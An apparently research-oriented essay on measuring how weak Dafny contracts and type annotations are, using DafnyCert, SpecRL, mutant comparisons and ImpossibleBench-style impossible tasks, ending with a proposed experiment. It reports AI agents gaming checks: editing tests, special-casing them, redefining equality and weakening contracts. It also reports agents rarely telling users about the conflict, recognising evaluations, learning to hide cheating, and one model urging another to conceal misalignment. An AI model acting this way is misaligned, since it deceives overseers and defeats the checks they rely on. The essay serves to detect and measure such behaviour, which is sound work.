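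Comparing a contract with its original can't show whether the original was any good. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measure specification strength directly, by asking how many results a contract allows for each valid input. They use four labels:

- **strong**: valid inputs exist, and each has exactly one allowed result;
- **weak**: some valid input has more than one allowed result;
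- **vacuous**: no input is valid;
- **infeasible**: some valid input has no allowed result.

Suppose an agent weakens the postcondition of `withdraw` to `result >= 0`. For a balance of 100 and an amount of 20, the contract now allows 80, 0, 5,000 and every other non-negative number. To certify that it is weak, DafnyCert looks for another body that satisfies the same contract, together with an input on which the two bodies disagree:

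```dafny
method withdraw_other(balance: int, amount: int) returns (result: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= balance
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny verifies both bodies. Running them on 100 and 20 gives 80 and 0, which settles the question.

A certificate of strength needs a proof, because no finite number of examples can show that a contract never allows two results. DafnyCert writes a method that calls the original twice on equal inputs and promises equal results. In simplified form:

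```dafny
method withdraw_check(balance: int, amount: int)
  returns (one: int, two: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= balance
  ensures one == two
{
  one := withdraw(balance, amount);
  two := withdraw(balance, amount);
}
```

Dafny analyzes each call using only the contract. If the contract is `result == balance - amount`, the two results must be equal and the check passes. If it is `result >= 0`, Dafny can prove only that neither result is negative, so the check fails.

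DafnyCert certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically. The researchers completed four more by hand, and a Claude agent completed the last 336 for $90. A validator rechecks every certificate, so nobody has to trust whatever produced it. Overall, 3,323 specifications (85%) were weak.

Many of these weak files had been labelled strong. One source, VeriEquivBench, contains 359 single-method files labelled strong, but 252 of them (70.2%) turned out to be weak. In one, a method should compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition requires only `result >= 0`, so a body that always returns 0 passes.

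The 70.2% is better evidence about those labels than about contracts in general. VeriEquivBench labelled each specification by the step at which a language model produced it, without anyone assessing its strength. People labelled the specifications in the other source, Dafny-Synthesis, by hand. Going by the published counts, they called about 185 specifications strong, but 19 of those (10%) were weak. Human reviewers are evidently much more accurate than the automatic labels, but they still miss some weak contracts, even for small textbook functions.

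Weak specifications can also let bugs through in larger systems. Silva and colleagues cite a 2017 study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. When the researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the program still verified.

A weak contract can be the right one when several results are equally acceptable. If any of several shortest routes will do, a contract that allows all of them is better than one that arbitrarily requires a particular route. A strong contract can also require the wrong result. For a withdrawal, `result == balance + amount` allows exactly one answer, but it adds the amount instead of subtracting it. A contract that leaves out the bank's fee also allows exactly one answer, which is wrong whenever a fee is due.

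### Testing a contract with wrong answers

A graded measure can show that one weak contract is weaker than another, which the labels strong and weak can't. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such a measure in *SpecRL* to train models that write contracts for existing code. They run a method on an input, record the result and replace it with a wrong one. A good contract should reject the input paired with the wrong result. The share of such pairs that a contract rejects estimates its strength.

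The table applies both measures to five contracts for `withdraw`, using four invented wrong results for withdrawing 20 from a balance of 100: 120, 100, 0 and −5. In the table, b is the balance, a is the amount and r is the result.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Results allowed for 20 from 100 | DafnyCert's label | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ a ≤ b | r = b − a | 1 | strong | 4 of 4 |
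| 0 ≤ a ≤ b | 0 ≤ r ≤ b | 101 | weak | 2 of 4 |
| 0 ≤ a ≤ b | r ≥ 0 | unlimited | weak | 1 of 4 |
| 0 ≤ a ≤ b | true | unlimited | weak | 0 of 4 |
| a = 0 and b ≥ 0 | r = b − a | not a valid input | strong | 0 of 4 |

The last row shows a serious gap in the exact measure. Narrowing the precondition removes almost every useful case, but each of the few remaining inputs still has one allowed result, so the label stays strong. Huang and colleagues' measure detects this edit because a contract rejects no wrong results for inputs outside its precondition.

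During training, a model scores 0.05 for output that contains a Dafny program, another 0.15 if the program compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. It scores up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the share of wrong results that the contract rejects. The total score is zero if the model changes the code, adds an assumption or writes a trivial contract such as `ensures true`.

On a benchmark not used in training, the largest model's contracts rejected 24.3% of wrong results, up from 18.2%, but they still accepted about three-quarters.

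A contract has to pass the verifier before its rejections of wrong results are counted, because a postcondition of "false" would reject every result, right or wrong. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, the contracts rejected 29.4% of wrong results instead of 22.2%, but fewer of the contracts verified than before this training began.

The measure takes the existing code as correct, which is a problem if the same agent wrote it. Suppose the body of `withdraw` adds the amount instead of subtracting it. The measure then records 120 as the expected result of withdrawing 20 from 100, counts the correct result, 80, as wrong, and gives a contract credit for rejecting it. For oversight, the expected results have to come from another source, such as a version of the code that people have already accepted.

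### Mutants before and after an edit

Mutants, the slightly altered copies of a program used in the blame experiments, extend the idea to ordinary types as well as contracts. A tool makes many of them and counts how many the checker rejects. To measure an agent's edit:

1. Make mutants of the code as it stood before the edit.
2. Run the checker on them with the old annotations.
3. Put the agent's annotations on the same mutants and run the checker again.
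4. Compare the numbers rejected.

In an invented example, a tool makes 200 mutants of a TypeScript program. The type checker rejects 60 with the old annotations and 42 with the new ones. The share rejected falls from 30% to 21%, and the loss of checking power is

1 − 42/60 = 30%.

Suppose the new annotations miss 18 mutants that the old ones caught and catch no new ones. If the mutants are independent, the usual 95% interval for that loss runs from about 18% to 42%. The true uncertainty is greater because several mutants may depend on the same annotation. The same totals could also arise if the new annotations missed 30 mutants that the old ones caught and caught 12 that the old ones missed, so a report should give losses and gains separately. The original code must pass under both sets of annotations. Otherwise the checker may reject every mutant for an error unrelated to the mutation.

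Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program, make a single score hard to interpret, as the DafnyCert study found. For 324 methods that it couldn't certify automatically, the tool used the share of mutants rejected instead. Equivalent mutants kept 61 of the 72 strong specifications below 100%, while 21 weak ones reached 100% because the tool had made no mutant that exposed their weakness. Comparing the same mutants before and after an edit avoids much of the problem with equivalent mutants, since one that passes both times doesn't affect the ratio.

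Verifying hundreds of mutants is slow, but a small fraction of them can expose most of the same weak specifications. Silva and colleagues tested 49 kinds of mutation on a sample of 491 methods. Replacing a method's whole body with default values, such as 0 or an empty list, exposed 73% of the weak specifications that the full set exposed and needed 0.6% as many mutants. A team could run that test on every contract an agent writes or edits.

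The score's meaning still depends on which mutations are used. If most of them replace a number with text, changing number types to `any` looks very harmful and weakening a postcondition looks harmless. Like the bug replays, a count of mutants also doesn't measure how much harm each fault would do.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

These measures compare annotations, so they can miss an agent that leaves the annotations alone and cheats in the code. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids the need to judge each case by using tasks that have no honest solution. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the written requirements. Some tasks alter one expected value, for example by requiring a prime-checking function to reject 7. Others keep the correct test and add one that contradicts it. The instructions tell the agent to stop and report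 faulty tests, so an agent whose program passes must have broken the rules.

On the harder set, built from real software issues, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. To pass, it edited tests, wrote special cases for them, counted calls so that the same input could give two results, and redefined what "equal" meant. On simpler, single-function problems with an altered value, it passed 2.9%.

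Instructions and permissions made a large difference. GPT-5 passed 92% of the simpler problems with contradictory tests under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. *ImpossibleBench* also found that hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero but hurt performance on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write special cases to pass them. For contracts, the corresponding precaution is to make the specification file read-only rather than hide it, since an agent can't write a proof without seeing what it has to prove.

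Newer models still cheat on impossible coding tasks. In September and October 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave each model 120 attempts at such tasks, and GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of them. Across 264 cheating episodes, three models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 (27%). GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas, so asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing its work.

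Cheating also distorts other measurements. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests...* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

Some of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) dropped 54 of the 348 altered-value tasks based on real issues, and 66 of the 348 contradictory ones, because their changed test files failed to compile, used undefined names or lacked a necessary file. The original quality check did not exclude these tasks because it required each task to fail both with the correct fix and with no fix, and a task with a broken test file fails in both cases.

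The broken tasks could have raised or lowered the scores. GPT-5's 76% is about 264 passes in 348 tasks. If none of those passes came from the 54 broken tasks, its pass rate on the 294 sound tasks was 264/294, or 90%. If it passed all 54, perhaps by repairing the test files, the rate was 210/294, or 71%. Cheating was common in either case, but a small difference between two models on this benchmark would mean little.

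Contracts allow a cleaner version of the same idea. Suppose `withdraw` requires 0 < a ≤ b and must satisfy

r = b − a and r > b.

Together these imply a < 0, so no result is allowed and the contract is infeasible in DafnyCert's sense. A solver can prove this before any agent sees the task. An agent that delivers a "verified" program must have changed the contract, bypassed the verifier or found a bug in it. Such tasks measure how an agent behaves when it is stuck, but not how often it gets stuck in ordinary work. The rate of cheating on them is therefore not the rate at which it weakens checks in real projects.

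### When developers train agents on the measure

All of these measures become less informative once they are part of an agent's reward. An agent penalized for each `any` can instead write `object` followed by an unchecked assertion, or a union of every type that might appear. The count of `any` falls, but the type checker may catch no more mistakes than before.

A contract can be overfitted to the wrong results it is checked against, just as code can be overfitted to a test suite. For a balance of 100 and an amount of 20, a contract could forbid only the results 120, 100, 0 and −5. The correct code meets this contract, which rejects all four examples from the table and almost nothing else. Fresh examples would expose the weakness, but SpecRL built its examples once and reused them throughout training. A fixed set of mutations has the same problem.

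DafnyCert's definition is harder to overfit because a certificate of strength covers every valid input. But an agent can make its contract strong by copying the code into it, as a postcondition that the result equals whatever the body computes. Such a contract is strong even when the code is wrong, and reading it takes as long as reading the program. Training for strength alone could therefore produce contracts that don't save human attention as they are supposed to. Training would also have to penalize long contracts and limit which preconditions the agent may add.

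A low rate of detected cheating also becomes ambiguous. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, audit failures fell as training went on, which the researchers attribute to agents abandoning tricks that no longer worked. But the same decline would have appeared if agents had found a trick missing from the audit's list. The researchers audited the finished program rather than the agent's reasoning, citing a 2025 finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues that penalising reasoning that reveals cheating teaches models to hide it.

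METR (2026) raises the same concern about whole models. If OpenAI's future models misbehave much less in tests, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection. Its evidence includes incidents in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal misalignment. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. An agent that recognises an impossible task as a test could report the conflict during the test and still loosen a type in ordinary work.

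Keeping some measures out of training is a partial defence. A developer might reward agents for leaving contracts unchanged, then evaluate them with kinds of mutation not used in training. If audit failures fall while the loss of checking power on these hidden mutants stays the same or grows, the agents have learned to satisfy the audit without preserving checking power. The hidden measure also becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between models, so someone has to renew it.

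### An experiment that combines the measures

Existing evidence does not settle how often agents weaken annotations in ordinary work, whether pressure from the checker causes them to do so, or how agents compare with people on the same tasks. One experiment could address all three questions.

The experiment would use 1,000 past changes, 25 from each of 40 typed repositories. For each change, researchers would restore the code as it stood beforehand and give an agent the original request. The agent would do every task twice, in separate sessions. In one, it could submit only code that passes the type checker. In the other, it could run the checker but submit code that still has errors. If agents loosen types mainly to get past the checker, they should do so more often when passing is required. If they do it equally often either way, habit is the likelier explanation, and relaxing the requirement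 wouldn't help.

Each task's human edit serves as the comparison because it started from the same code and had the same purpose. Older changes may be in the agent's training data, but people may have used agents to write recent ones. Researchers could hire programmers to do some recent tasks unaided and see whether the results differ from those on the older changes.

For each edit, the experiment would then automatically measure the number of escape hatches added and removed, the coverage of the old expressions, and the share of old mutants rejected. Few repositories contain contracts, so the contract comparison and the test for strength would need a smaller set of projects in Dafny or Verus. The experiment should also record whether each change works, because an agent that submits no changes would show no weakening.

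These tools don't measure whether a loosening was justified. If a bank introduces overdrafts, the contract that a balance never falls below zero has to be removed, and every measure will correctly show a loss of checking power. People who know the project would therefore judge each loosened annotation without knowing who wrote it. They would see the request and the code before and after, and decide whether the old annotation was wrong, the type system couldn't express the right one, or a precise type was available. Agents may have a recognisable style, so the judges should also guess who wrote each edit. If they guess much better than chance, the judging wasn't blind.

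Replacing these judges with language models would be risky. When *ProgramBench* (2026) used nine models to detect cheating in another set of programming tasks, they disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks attempted by the stronger agents. The workload for human judges looks manageable. If 15% of the 3,000 edits loosened something and each took five minutes to judge, each judge would need about 38 hours. At least two people should judge every case, and some cases should have known answers, to show how reliable the judges are.

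Another 100 tasks, modelled on ImpossibleBench, would have types or contracts that no program can satisfy. Scoring them would require no judgement, and the results would show whether agents that rarely loosen types on ordinary tasks do so when they cannot finish honestly.

The analysis has to group results by repository, because changes to the same project share its habits, settings and reviewers. If m is the number of tasks per repository and ρ the correlation between tasks in the same one, n tasks carry about as much information about the overall rate as

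n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With 25 tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 tasks are worth about 294. Adding repositories therefore helps more than adding tasks to each. Comparing the two conditions on the same task removes much of this shared variation, so the effect of a compulsory checker should be easier to measure than the overall rate of weakening. Researchers should also report how many repositories show the effect, because an average of 2% could mean a little weakening everywhere or one project in which an agent replaced half the types.
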